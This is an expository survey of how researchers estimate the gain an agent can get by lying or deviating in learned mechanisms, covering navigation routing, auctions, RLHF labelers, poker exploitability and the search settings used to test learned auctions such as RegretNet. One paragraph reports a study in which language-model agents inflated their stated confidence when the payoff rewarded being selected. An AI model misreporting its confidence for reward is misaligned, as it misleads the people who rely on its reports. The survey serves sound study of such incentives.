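# Measuring how much an agent can gain by lying or deviating in learned multi-agent systems

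## What is being measured, and why it cannot be computed exactly

Many systems that coordinate several parties depend on information that only those parties have, such as what each bidder in an auction would pay or where each driver using a navigation service is going. Economists call the design of rules for these systems mechanism design, and researchers have recently begun to train neural networks to serve as the rules. A participant may do better by lying to such a network, or by ignoring what it assigns, than by being honest and compliant. Researchers estimate that advantage with methods from auction theory, reinforcement learning and computer poker.

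In a city where most drivers use one navigation service, each driver enters a start and a destination, and the service sends back directions. The service computes a traffic pattern from these reports, so a driver who enters a false destination can make it compute the wrong one, a problem Pai and Roth (2013) describe in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*. *Inducing Approximately Optimal Flow Using Truthful Mediators* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2015) considers a service that also sets road tolls, and identifies two ways a driver can profit from lying. The false report can lower the tolls on the road the driver will really take, and it can change the routes that other drivers receive, which reduces traffic on that road. The driver then ignores the directions and drives to their real destination.

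In *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games*, Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025) train a neural network to recommend how each agent should act, and liken it to the routing app Waze. A driver's *type* is the private information that determines their payoffs, in this case their destination. A *type profile* contains one type for each driver, and the *prior* is the probability distribution over type profiles. The network is the *mechanism*. It takes the reported types and returns a *policy* for each driver, which is a rule that maps what the driver observes to their next action. A *misreport* is a reported type that differs from the true one. A *deviation* is when one agent misreports, follows a policy other than the recommended one, or does both. The *gain* from a deviation is the agent's expected payoff from deviating minus its expected payoff from reporting its true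 type and following the recommended policy. A mechanism has *incentive compatibility* when no agent has a deviation with positive gain.

Guresti and colleagues measure the gain from lying and disobeying together. An agent may gain the most from a lie that gives the other agents policies that are easy to exploit, but it then needs a policy of its own that exploits them. A *best response* is the policy that gets an agent the most reward against given policies of the others.

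Pai and Roth also give an example that can be worked by hand, because it has only two types, one possible lie and a known formula for the outcome. People must go to the beach or to the mountains, and everyone likes company. If a fraction p of them go to the beach, a mountain type gets 5p there and 10(1 − p) in the mountains, while a beach type gets 10p at the beach and 5(1 − p) in the mountains. A planner collects the reported types and sends everyone to the place that the minority prefers. Suppose 51 of 101 people are mountain types. If everyone is honest, they all go to the beach, and each mountain type gets 5. If one mountain type claims to be a beach type, the reported majority flips, everyone goes to the mountains, and the liar gets 10, for a gain of 5. With 60 mountain types, the same lie changes nothing. If each of the other 100 people is equally likely to be either type, they split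 evenly in about 8 percent of type profiles, so the average gain from lying is about 0.4.

The same problem turns up when several people teach one machine. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), two simulated people each give a robot one demonstration in a small grid world. The robot pools the demonstrations, infers a single reward function to explain them, and acts to maximise it. Here the type is a person's true preferences, and the misreport is a distorted demonstration. A solver looks for the second person's best demonstration by weighing the reward collected during it against the robot's later behaviour. Because the robot averages the two paths, the second person has to exaggerate by as much as the first person pulls in the other direction. Honesty was the best choice when the two had similar preferences, but when their preferences differed, the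 solver found a distorted path that shifted the inferred reward.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study methods that train a policy on several people's comparisons. They prove that, for one existing method, a single strategic labeler can in the worst case make the learned policy almost arbitrarily bad. The labeler does this by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody, including the labeler, cares about.

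Language models already respond to such incentives. In its main experiment, *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) held each agent's evidence and initial confidence in its answer fixed and varied only the payoff rule. When the rule rewarded being selected, stated confidence rose by 0.218 over a neutral re-report, and 95.8 percent of eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection. When the rule also scored the accuracy of the stated confidence, the rise fell to 0.070, but 51.6 percent still crossed.

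### Why learned mechanisms need measuring

Some mechanisms need no measurement because a single proof covers every type profile. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and William Vickrey showed in 1961 that honest bidding is optimal whatever the others do. A bidder's own bid decides only whether they win, because another bidder's bid sets the price. Bidding above their true value therefore adds only wins that cost more than the item is worth to them, while bidding below it only gives up wins that would have been profitable.

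A neural network comes with no such argument, so its designers usually add a penalty instead. Guresti and colleagues, for instance, train for total welfare minus a weighted sum of the agents' gains from deviating. Training can still produce a network with some *violation* (the largest gain available to an agent) if that increases welfare enough. The penalty also relies on an estimate of the violation computed during training, which can be very inaccurate. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined four well-known designs for learned auctions and found that the standard tests systematically understate the violation, in some models by a factor of several hundred.

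Requiring exact incentive compatibility can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any fully truthful method for learning from k labelers achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible welfare. Practitioners have mostly not required it. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, list manipulable mechanisms in everyday use, including the auctions in which the US Treasury has sold bills since 1929 and the first-price auctions of large advertising exchanges. For all of these, the useful quantity to measure is how much an agent can gain by lying. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) likewise treats incentive compatibility as something "a platform measures rather than proves once" when people report their preferences to an AI proxy, because the gain from misleading the proxy is intractable to compute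 exactly but can be estimated from samples.

### Why exact computation fails

The violation is a maximum over all deviations, and there are usually far too many to try. Suppose an auction sells m items and a bidder's type is a value for each item. If each item allows Q possible bids, there are Qᵐ possible misreports, and the mechanism must be run on each one for every bidder and every type profile. In an example from You and colleagues, bids range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, so Q is 1,000. Two items then need a million evaluations. Ten items, a size on which researchers test learned auctions, need 10³⁰. At a billion evaluations a second, that would take about 30 trillion years for one bidder on one profile. Even a completed grid could miss the best lie, because payoffs can change abruptly between grid points. As Balcan and colleagues note, raising a bid just above the highest rival bid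 changes who gets the item.

When agents act repeatedly, a deviation is a whole policy. An exact best response can be found without listing every policy, by working back from the endings of the game and keeping the best action at each decision point. This still requires a pass through the entire game tree. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) calls this barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 10¹⁴ decision points. In the no-limit game, a player may bet any number of remaining chips, which gives thousands of possible actions in a single situation. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) puts that game at over 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Guresti and colleagues assume environments that come as simulators, with no written-out tree to traverse.

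Better algorithms will not remove this obstacle in general. *Simultaneous Bayesian Auctions and Computational Complexity* (Cai and Papadimitriou, 2014) studies bidders who compete in several second-price auctions at once, and constructs a case where choosing one bid requires solving a hard counting problem. Each of n items has a rival who bids high or low with equal probability, and the bidder should win exactly the items whose rivals bid low. The items won therefore encode a random true-or-false setting of the n variables in a logical formula. One further item is worth slightly less whenever that setting satisfies the formula, and its price is set so that buying it is profitable only if fewer than half of all settings do. To bid correctly, the bidder must know whether most of the 2ⁿ settings satisfy the formula. Checking whether a proposed bid is a best response is equally hard.

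Cai and Papadimitriou show that recognising even an approximate equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no bidder can gain more than a small amount by deviating) is NP-hard for a fixed error. A fast method that worked on every instance would lead to fast methods for every problem in NP, including many that have resisted fast algorithms for decades.

These are worst-case statements, and some real cases are easy. Guresti and colleagues computed the violation by brute force in two repeated games with two types and two actions per player. For ten learned single-item auctions in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026), exact verification by integer programming took 21 to 100 minutes. Where an exact method works, it is also a much better choice. Timbers and colleagues report that an exact best response in Leduc poker, a toy version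 of the game, takes 30 microseconds to compute, while their learned substitute takes 150 seconds.

### What a search can prove

In all other cases, the evaluator has to search for a deviation that increases the agent's utility, sampling type profiles from the prior and holding the other agents' policies fixed. With trained policies, this search is often itself a reinforcement learning run, because fixing the other agents' policies leaves an ordinary single-agent problem.

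Such a search gives only a lower bound on the violation. Let G(d) be the true gain from a deviation d, and let V be the violation, which is the maximum gain. Then G(d) ≤ V for any deviation the search finds. If a driver's lie saves three minutes on average, the violation is at least three minutes, whether a careful optimiser found the lie or somebody guessed it. The difference V − G(d) is the *search gap*. It is never negative, and nobody can tell how large it is without knowing V.

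The proof depends on an unbiased score. Each deviation's score is an average over sampled profiles, so a search that tries thousands of deviations and keeps the one with the best average will tend to keep one whose average is high by chance. This *selection bias* pushes the estimate up and can show a positive gain in a mechanism that has no violation. Scoring the chosen deviation on *held-out profiles*, which the search did not use, removes the bias and leaves ordinary sampling error.

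Failing to find a profitable deviation proves much less than finding one. Timbers and colleagues tested their learned deviator in simplified no-limit poker against crude opponents for which the maximum possible gain is known exactly. Against a player who always calls, it gained 1.61 big blinds per game out of a possible 2.33, or 69 percent. An older method called local best response, which looks only a short way ahead and assumes that no more bets will follow, gained 2.31. Against a player who acts at random, the learned deviator did better, gaining 8.71 out of a possible 8.80, while the older method gained 5.69. Anyone who had run only one of the two methods would have missed about a third of the possible gain against one of these opponents, and could not have told this from the result.

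Their chess experiment failed more completely. The deviator learned to beat an agent trained on 50,000 batches of data, but it found no way to beat versions trained on 100,000 or more. Those versions were far from unbeatable, since the final one could not defeat the chess program Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the deviator, which started from random play, never won a game and so had nothing to learn from.

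Local best response, a method that needs little computation, has produced both outcomes in poker. Lisý and Bowling used it to show that the leading no-limit programs of the time were remarkably far from equilibrium, and no later work can overturn that, since the winning deviations exist. *DeepStack* (2017), which introduced a stronger poker program, reports that those older programs lose four times as much to local best response as a player who folds every hand. Local best response found no winning deviation against DeepStack and lost heavily to it. The paper could conclude only that either DeepStack is substantially harder to exploit or finding its weaknesses takes a search that looks further ahead.

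## Choosing which gain to estimate

The measured gain depends on what the deviator knows when it chooses its deviation. A driver who enters a false destination knows their own destination but not anyone else's, while a bidder who has seen the rival bids knows more and can profit more from a lie. The gain also depends on whether the evaluator averages over the deviator's possible types or looks for the type with the most to gain. These two choices give four quantities, and in the simple auction worked through below, the largest is twelve times the smallest.

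### Four definitions

Let t be the deviator's type, r the type it reports, and s the types of the other agents, who report honestly. The gain g(t, r, s) is the deviator's payoff from reporting r minus its payoff from reporting t. E is an average over the prior, and when types are correlated, Eₛ averages over s conditional on t. Economists use *interim* for the point when an agent knows only its own type, and *ex post* for the point when all reports have been made.

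- The *average interim gain* is Eₜ[ maxᵣ Eₛ[ g(t, r, s) ] ]. The deviator knows its own type and picks the report that does best on average against the others. The evaluator then averages over the deviator's types.
- The *worst-type interim gain* is maxₜ maxᵣ Eₛ[ g(t, r, s) ]. The deviator knows just as much, but the evaluator keeps only the type that gains the most.
- The *expected ex-post gain* is Eₜ[ Eₛ[ maxᵣ g(t, r, s) ] ]. The deviator sees everyone's types before it picks a report, so it can fit a separate lie to each type profile. The largest gain on one profile is the *ex-post regret*, and this quantity is its average.
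- The *worst-case ex-post gain* is maxₜ maxₛ maxᵣ g(t, r, s), the largest ex-post regret on any type profile.

An average never exceeds a maximum, so the average interim gain is at most the worst-type interim gain, and the expected ex-post gain is at most the worst-case ex-post gain. A deviator who sees the others' types can ignore them, so the average interim gain is at most the expected ex-post gain. *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss* (Conitzer, Feng and colleagues, 2020) proves this as a lemma. For the same reason, the worst-type interim gain is at most the worst-case ex-post gain.

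Either the worst-type interim gain or the expected ex-post gain can be larger. Taking the worst type instead of averaging over types raises the interim gain, while giving the agent more information when it chooses its deviation raises the ex-post gain.

These orderings determine what we can conclude from a search result. If a deviator that knows only its own type finds a lie with an average gain of 0.05, then all four quantities are at least 0.05. If the deviator needed to see the others' types, the result gives no information about either interim gain. Upper limits carry over in the opposite direction. A proof that the expected ex-post gain is at most ε also limits the average interim gain to ε, but it gives a much weaker limit on the worst type's gain. Conitzer and colleagues note that with m equally likely types, the worst-type gain can be as large as mε. In one of their examples, a single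 type out of m gains ε by lying and the rest gain nothing, so the average is only ε/m.

### A first-price auction

Two bidders compete for one item. The higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each bidder's value for the item is uniform between 0 and 1, independent of the other's, and both are asked to bid their true value. An honest bidder always gets a payoff of zero, because a winner pays what the item is worth to them. The gain from a lie therefore equals the payoff from that lie.

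Suppose a bidder with value v bids b against an honest rival. The rival's value is below b with probability b, so the bidder's expected payoff is b(v − b). The best bid is b = v/2, which gives an expected payoff of v²/4. For example, a bidder with value 0.6 should bid 0.3. It then wins 30 percent of the time and makes a profit of 0.3 when it wins, so its expected gain is 0.09. Averaging v²/4 over all values gives an average interim gain of 1/12, or about 0.083. The largest interim gain is 0.25, for a bidder with v = 1.

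If the bidder can see the rival's value w, it bids just above w when w is below v and keeps almost v − w. When w is above v, no winning bid is profitable. The expected ex-post gain, averaged over all pairs of values, is 1/6, or 0.167. The worst-case ex-post gain is 1, which occurs when v = 1 and w = 0 because the bidder gets an item worth 1 for almost nothing.

The worst-type interim gain is larger than the expected ex-post gain here, but a small change to the rules reverses this. If the winner pays half of their report, the expected payoff from reporting r is r(v − r/2), which is largest at r = v. Honesty is therefore optimal for every type, and both interim gains are zero. A bidder who sees w can still profit by lying in two cases. If v is above w, reporting just above w cuts the price from v/2 to w/2. If v is between w/2 and w, an honest report loses, but reporting just above w wins the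 item for w/2, which is less than v. These lies contribute 1/12 and 1/24 to the expected ex-post gain, for a total of 0.125.

In Pai and Roth's game, a planner sends everyone to the beach or the mountains. A lie either flips the outcome in the liar's favour or changes nothing, so always lying does as well as lying selectively, and an agent gains nothing by seeing the others' types. With 101 people who are equally likely to be either type, three of the quantities are about 0.4, while the worst case is 5.

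| | First-price auction | Winner pays half their report | Beach or mountains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average interim gain | 0.083 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Worst-type interim gain | 0.25 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Expected ex-post gain | 0.167 | 0.125 | 0.4 |
| Worst-case ex-post gain | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |

The name a paper gives to a gain does not reliably indicate which quantity it measured. Balcan and colleagues use "ex-ante" for the gain from one fixed misreport, chosen before the agent learns its own type. In the first-price auction, the best such bid is 0.25, which gains 0.0625. *Enabling First-Order Gradient-Based Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Markets* (Kohring, Pieroth and Bichler, 2023) uses the same term for the payoff of a whole bidding strategy, which may choose a different bid for each value. The gain is then 0.083, which is the average of the interim gains. Guresti and colleagues call their condition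 Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility, a name that usually refers to interim gains, but their formula selects the best misreport for each combination of all agents' types before averaging, so it gives an expected ex-post gain.

### Which of the four to use

Interim gains usually match what real participants know. In *Games and Meta-Games*, Lubin (2015) compares several of these measures for markets in bundles of goods and objects that the ex-post ones assume bidders have full information about each other. Lubin also considers the worst-case ex-post gain too conservative where large gains are possible, because it describes only a rare, extreme case and distracts the designer from typical ones. Lubin prefers the average interim gain, although it is among the hardest to compute.

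Estimating an interim gain is difficult because the evaluator has to average the payoff from each candidate report over many draws of the other agents' types before comparing it with the next candidate. An ex-post search handles each type profile separately, so it needs no such average. In *Data Market Design through Deep Learning*, Ravindranath, Jiang and Parkes (2023) reduce the computation for interim gains by reusing results. When types are independent, the average outcome of reporting r does not depend on the agent's true type. They can therefore compute it once, for an agent whose true type is r, and use it again to score r as a lie for every other type.

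Work on learned auctions mostly uses the expected ex-post gain, partly because it can show whether honesty is optimal whatever the other bidders report. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) introduced RegretNet, a neural network that sets an auction's allocations and payments and is designed to achieve this property. If the prior covers every type profile, an auction has the property exactly when its expected ex-post gain is zero for every bidder. An interim gain of zero is a weaker guarantee, because it depends on the prior being right. In the auction where the winner pays half their report, suppose the rival's value turns out to be uniform between 0 and 0.5. A bidder with value 1 can then report 0.5, still win every time, and pay 0.25 instead of 0.5.

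Whether to average over types depends on whose incentives matter. *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* (Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka, 2019) distinguishes an advertiser, who wants to know the gain at their own value, from a platform that buys advertising space for many clients and wants the gain to be low for all of them. In the first-price auction, an advertiser with value 0.6 would estimate the gain at that value, 0.09, while the platform would estimate the largest gain at any value, 0.25. The platform's problem is harder, and the error bound for the paper's algorithms grows with the square of the number of possible bids, compared with linearly for the advertiser.

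A worst-type figure is also more useful for repairing a mechanism. Conitzer and colleagues give a procedure that completely removes the interim gain from a mechanism with independent types and a worst-type interim gain of at most ε. Welfare does not fall, and revenue falls by at most ε for each possible type of each agent. If the limit is on the expected ex-post gain instead, the same guarantee holds only when all types are equally likely. For unequal probabilities, they prove that no such repair is possible in general, even with a single agent.

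### What samples can estimate

The expected ex-post gain is an average over type profiles, so a sample average estimates it. Dütting and colleagues draw L profiles, find the best misreport for each, and average the L gains. The average interim gain needs two layers of sampling, one for the deviator's type and one for the others' types.

For the worst-type interim gain, the evaluator samples the other agents' types but must search over the deviator's. Kohring and colleagues lay an evenly spaced grid over the possible bids, average each bid's payoff over sampled opponents, and take the largest loss over all values and bidders. Such a grid can miss a profitable bid, as an example from Balcan and colleagues shows. A bidder with value 1 in a first-price auction considers only the bids 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the sampled rival bids are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the best bid on the grid gains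 0.25, close to the true maximum of 0.3. If the rival bids all lie between 0.775 and 0.85, no bid on the grid gains anything, although bidding just above 0.85 gains 0.15. Balcan and colleagues prove that their estimate converges if payoffs are bounded and the jumps in payoff do not cluster in this way. They also assume independent types, so the same sample of opponents can be used for every type of the deviator.

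No such conditions make samples enough to estimate the worst-case ex-post gain, because a single type profile can determine it. Suppose a learned auction has a fault that lets a bidder gain 1, but only on one type profile in a million. A sample of 1,000 profiles misses the fault 99.9 percent of the time. The fault adds at most a millionth to the expected ex-post gain, so missing it hardly affects that estimate, but the worst-case estimate can be too low by up to 1. Balcan and colleagues exclude worst-case notions because they do not depend on the distribution of types, so samples from that distribution cannot measure them. The largest gain in a sample is still a lower bound on the worst-case gain.

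Balcan and colleagues use the worst-type interim gain, which is the maximum of an average over the other agents' types. They contrast it with the expected regret used by Dütting and colleagues, which is the average of a maximum, taken over everyone's types. The worst-type interim gain and expected regret are 0.25 and 0.167, respectively, in the first-price auction, and 0 and 0.125 when the winner pays half. A guarantee about one measure therefore can't replace a guarantee about the other.

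### Lying, disobeying and doing both

Where the mechanism assigns policies, an agent can disobey as well as lie. Let own(r, s) be the policy that the mechanism assigns to the deviator, others(r, s) the policies it assigns to everyone else, and U the deviator's expected payoff, given its true type t. The deviator can then reach the following payoffs:

- by lying alone, maxᵣ U(own(r, s), others(r, s); t)
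- by disobeying alone, max over policies π of U(π, others(t, s); t)
- by doing both, the maximum over r and π of U(π, others(r, s); t)

Subtracting the honest, obedient payoff U(own(t, s), others(t, s); t) from each of these gives a gain on one type profile. The joint gain is at least as large as either separate gain, because the deviating agent can always report honestly or follow its assigned policy.

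The gain from lying and disobeying together can also be positive when the gain from each alone is zero. Suppose an honest driver who follows directions arrives in 30 minutes, and no other route is faster given where the service has sent everyone else. Disobeying alone then gains nothing. Lying alone gains nothing either, because a driver who enters a false destination and follows the directions ends up in the wrong place. But if the lie also causes the service to send other cars away from the road the driver wants, lying and then ignoring the directions might get the driver there in 26 minutes. An evaluator who tested only lying alone and disobeying alone would miss this four-minute gain.

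Ravindranath and colleagues face the same problem in markets for information. A seller knows the state of the world, and each buyer reports a type, which consists of their beliefs about the state and the value of acting correctly. The seller charges a price and recommends an action. They write separate conditions for truthfulness, for obedience, and for what they call double deviations, in which a buyer misreports and then takes a different action from the one recommended. The price depends only on the reports, so it drops out of the obedience condition. It remains in the condition for double deviations, where a misreport can change both the price and the information the buyer gets.

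*Information Design with Elicitation and Strategic Coordination* (2023) derives how much a player who lies about their type can add to their payoff by also disobeying the recommendation they receive. In its model, a player who misstates their type by d does best to shift their action away from the recommendation by kd, where k measures how strongly the best action depends on the type. This shift adds k²d²/2 to the payoff from the lie alone. The paper identifies a range of mechanisms in which obedience holds but double deviations are profitable.

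Separate tests for lying and disobeying are enough in the special case where an agent's type only multiplies its payoff, a result the paper credits to its authors' earlier work. Every type then ranks the available actions the same way, so a recommendation that is best for the reported type is also best for the true type, and a liar gains nothing more by disobeying. A bidder's type may work like this, but a driver's destination does not, because it changes which road is best.

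The joint gain also depends on what the deviator learns between lying and acting. If it sees only its own recommendation, its policy can depend on that and on what it observes later. If the mechanism publishes everyone's policies, as the recommender of Guresti and colleagues does, the deviator chooses its lie without knowing the others' types, then chooses its policy knowing what they will do. The gain is then Eₜ[ maxᵣ Eₛ[ max over π ] ] minus the honest payoff. It is between the average interim gain of a deviator who must commit to a policy in advance and the expected ex-post gain.

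### The gain from not taking part

An agent may also do better by staying out. Economists call a mechanism *individually rational* if no agent would do better that way. In an auction, a bidder who stays out gets zero, so an honest bidder's payoff must not be negative. Conitzer and colleagues distinguish an interim version, which requires each type's expected payoff to be at least zero, from an ex-post version, which requires the payoff to be at least zero on every type profile. Dütting and colleagues guarantee the ex-post version by design. Their network charges each bidder a fraction, between 0 and 1, of the reported value of what they receive, so an honest bidder's payoff cannot be negative and there is no need to estimate the gain from staying out.

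Staying out is more complicated when agents share an environment. A driver who deletes the navigation app is still on the road and can choose a route that takes advantage of where the app sends everyone else. Guresti and colleagues therefore compare an agent's payoff from taking part with its payoff from staying out and playing a best response. The mechanism must then specify what the remaining agents do when one agent submits no report, so the designer has to train it for that case as well.

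The participation gain can be negative, unlike the gain from the best lie, which is never below zero because the deviator can always report honestly. Averaging over types can therefore hide an incentive to leave. If half of all types lose 4 by leaving and the other half gain 2, the average participation gain is −1, even though half the agents would leave. The definition in Guresti and colleagues averages in this way. Replacing each type's negative values with zero before averaging, or taking the maximum over types, would reveal the incentive.

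### Combining agents and comparing systems

Every quantity so far describes one agent. To describe a whole system, an evaluator can take the maximum of the agents' gains or their sum. The maximum shows whether any agent has a strong reason to deviate, and it is the ε in the usual definition of an approximate equilibrium. The sum also depends on how many agents can gain. If one agent can gain 0.1 and the others nothing, the maximum and the sum are both 0.1. If ten agents can each gain 0.01, the sum is still 0.1, but the maximum is 0.01.

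Research on games has standard names for these measures but uses them inconsistently. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software framework for reinforcement learning in games, defines *NashConv* as the sum of what each player gains by switching to a best response, and *exploitability* as NashConv divided by the number of players. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) defines exploitability as the largest gain by any single player. For three players with gains of 0.3, 0 and 0, exploitability is 0.1 under the first definition and 0.3 under the second.

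In a game with private information such as poker, a player choosing a best response sees their own cards but not the opponent's, so NashConv is the sum of the players' average interim gains. Timbers and colleagues use a shortcut that applies only to zero-sum games. In these games, the players' payoffs when nobody deviates sum to zero, so NashConv equals the sum of the best responses' payoffs. In most learned mechanisms, the payoffs from complying do not sum to zero, so the evaluator has to estimate them too.

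Sums are common in training because they are easier to optimise. The 2026 paper on exploitability descent points out that a maximum over players is hard to reduce with gradient methods. *ProportionNet* (2020), a learned auction that balances revenue against fairness, describes the violation as the sum of the bidders' ex-post regrets, averaged over type profiles. If this is zero, honesty is optimal for everyone, but a small positive value does not show how the gains are distributed. A sum can also be mistaken for a different measure. In the first-price auction, the two bidders' average interim gains add up to 0.167, which is also one bidder's expected ex-post gain.

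Finally, a gain depends on the units of payoff. If values in the first-price auction ran from 0 to 100 dollars, the average interim gain would be 8.33 dollars, although the incentives would be the same. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) avoids this by restricting payoffs to between 0 and 1, so a gain of ε is a fraction ε of the most anyone could gain by lying. Without such a restriction, multiplying an agent's payoffs by any factor multiplies the gain too, so a fixed limit that had to hold for every factor would rule out any gain.

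Dividing by the payoff range makes systems of different sizes comparable, but it can make a gain look small if the range includes rare extremes. If the longest possible trip takes three hours, saving three minutes is under 2 percent of the range, but it is 10 percent of a typical half-hour trip. Dividing by the honest payoff gives the 10 percent figure, which is closer to what a driver would notice. That method fails when the honest payoff is zero or close to it. In the first-price auction the honest payoff is zero, so the ratio is undefined. When the winner pays half their bid, the average honest payoff is 0.167, and the expected ex-post gain of 0.125 is 75 percent of that payoff but 12.5 percent of the largest possible value.

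## Searching for misreports when the outcome follows at once

In an auction or an election, the outcome follows directly from the reports, so the deviator makes only one decision. That decision can still be hard to optimise, because a bidder in a ten-item auction, for example, must choose ten numbers, and the best ten depend on what everyone else bids. Research on learned auctions, starting with RegretNet, mostly searches for the best misreport by gradient ascent on the bidder's payoff. Search settings differ widely between papers, and some miss almost all of the gain available from misreporting.

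### The standard search

RegretNet's allocation probabilities and payments change smoothly with the bids, so the bidder's payoff has a slope with respect to each number in the report. The software that trains the network can compute these slopes too. The standard test, which Dütting and colleagues introduced, has five steps:

1. Draw a type profile from the prior, choose a bidder, and hold the other bidders' reports at their true values.
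2. Draw L random misreports for the chosen bidder as starting points.
3. Move each misreport R times in the direction in which the bidder's payoff rises fastest. One move changes the misreport r to r + γ∇u(r), where u(r) is the payoff from reporting r, ∇u(r) is the list of its slopes, and γ is the step size. A bid that leaves the allowed range goes back to the nearest allowed value.
4. Keep the misreport with the highest payoff and subtract the payoff from honesty.
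5. Repeat this for every bidder and every test profile, and average the results.

The third step is called *projected gradient ascent*. The average estimates the expected ex-post gain, which papers on learned auctions call the regret. Dütting and colleagues used 1,000 starting points, 2,000 moves, a step size of 0.1 and 10,000 test profiles. That makes two million moves per bidder and profile, far fewer than the 10³⁰ misreports on a fine grid for ten items.

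Choosing the best of 1,000 misreports causes no selection bias here. The network's output determines the bidder's expected payoff exactly for any given reports, so no misreport can look better than it is because of noise. On each profile, the search may underestimate the true regret but cannot overestimate it. The average over profiles still has sampling error, which can make the estimate too high or too low.

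Training repeats the search after every update of the auction, so researchers use a much shorter version. Dütting and colleagues make 25 moves per update and start each search from the misreports found on the previous pass through the data. A short search does more harm in training than in testing because the network learns to reduce the gain the search finds, which it can do by removing profitable lies or by making them harder to find.

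Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention*, trained auctions to keep regret within a chosen budget. They searched for misreports using 50 steps in training and 1,000 in testing. For a RegretNet auction with three bidders, ten items and a budget of 0.01 percent of revenue, the estimated regret was 0.9 times the budget in training and 3.7 times in testing.

### How much the settings matter

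You et al. compared the search settings for four learned auctions, RegretNet, ALGnet, RegretFormer and CITransNet, and then measured the auctions' regret again with a stronger search. ALGnet, from *Auction Learning as a Two-Player Game* (Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg, 2020), is trained against a second network that proposes lies. RegretFormer, designed by Ivanov and colleagues, processes bids with the attention layers used in language models. CITransNet, from *A Context-Integrated Transformer-Based Neural Network for Auction Design* (2022), takes in background information about bidders and items as well as bids. The table gives the results for three bidders and ten items. CITransNet's bidders draw their values from a different prior, so its regret is not directly comparable with the others'.

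| Auction | Step size | Starting points (L) | Moves (R) | Regret, original search | Regret, stronger search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.00162 | 0.00162 |
| ALGnet | 0.001 | 300 | 300 | 0.00156 | 0.00473 |
| RegretFormer | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.00517 | 0.3658 |
| CITransNet | 0.001 | 100 | 200 | 0.00024 | 0.00482 |

ALGnet was slightly more truthful than RegretNet under the original searches, but its regret is almost three times as high under the stronger search. CITransNet's regret rises about twentyfold, to well above the 0.001 upper limit in its paper.

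RegretFormer's regret rises by a factor of about 71, although the figure in the paper's text is "over 40 times". The auction earns 6.18, or about 2.06 per bidder, so the average gain from lying is about 18 percent of the average bidder's payment. In an auction with two bidders, two items and a tighter regret budget, RegretFormer's regret rises from 0.00004 to 0.01831, a factor of more than 450.

You et al. probably measured a newly trained copy of RegretFormer. Ivanov et al. reported a regret of 0.00179 for three bidders and ten items, but the same search settings gave 0.00517 on the copy. The very large violation has therefore been shown for the copy, and the original network's violation may be larger or smaller.

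RegretNet's reported regret remains accurate in this setting because its original search for misreports was already thorough. With five bidders and ten items, the original search missed some of the regret, and the estimate rises somewhat, from 0.00472 to 0.00525.

You and colleagues also applied the search settings from three of the papers to each other's auctions:

| Auction measured | RegretNet's settings | ALGnet's settings | RegretFormer's settings |
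|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00040 | 0.00155 |
| ALGnet | 0.00478 | 0.00156 | 0.00389 |
| RegretFormer | 0.01059 | 0.14402 | 0.00517 |

No single set of search settings finds the most regret in every mechanism, and more computation does not guarantee a better estimate. ALGnet's settings find only a quarter of the known regret in RegretNet, but in RegretFormer they find almost 14 times as much as RegretNet's settings do, while using less than a twentieth as many moves. RegretFormer's settings, with one starting point and 1,000 moves, find more than twice as much regret in ALGnet as ALGnet's own settings, which use 300 starting points with 300 moves each.

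The step size probably explains much of ALGnet's result. Bids range from 0 to 1, and where the payoff rises by 1 for each unit of the bid, 300 moves with a step size of 0.001 shift the bid by only 0.3. Many of the searches may have ended while the payoff was still rising. You et al. ran searches of different lengths from 300 starting points, and the estimated regret was 0.00014 after 100 moves, 0.00156 after 300, 0.00389 after 500 and 0.00463 after 1,000. Another 1,000 moves added only 0.00004.

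Adding starting points helped much less than adding moves. With 2,000 moves per starting point, going from 300 to 1,000 starting points raised the estimate only from 0.00467 to 0.00478. For the same total number of moves, a search with 300 starting points and 1,000 moves each took 6.3 hours and gave an estimate of 0.00463, while one with 1,000 starting points and 300 moves each took 6.7 hours and gave 0.00259.

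ALGnet's original search was accurate in small auctions. With two items, You et al. could try every misreport on a grid with a spacing of 0.001, and the search came within 0.00001 of the grid's result for one, two and five bidders. Validating the search on two items would therefore not have revealed that it missed two thirds of the regret on ten.

### Why slopes mislead

A first-price auction shows how following the slope can fail. Suppose a bidder values the item at 0.8 and the rival bids 0.5. The best bid is just above 0.5, for a payoff of almost 0.3. If the search starts at 0.3, the bid loses and so do slightly higher bids, so the slope is zero and the bid never moves. If the search starts at 0.7, the bid wins, and the slope is −1 because lowering the bid lowers the price by the same amount. The bid falls towards 0.5 and the payoff rises, until a step takes the bid below 0.5. The payoff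 and slope then become zero, and the search is stuck.

If the evaluator scores only the last misreport of each search, neither search finds a gain, even though the second passed through a bid worth almost 0.3. You et al. describe the usual procedure as keeping the candidate with the highest final payoff. Recording the best misreport along each path takes almost no extra computation and can only raise the estimate.

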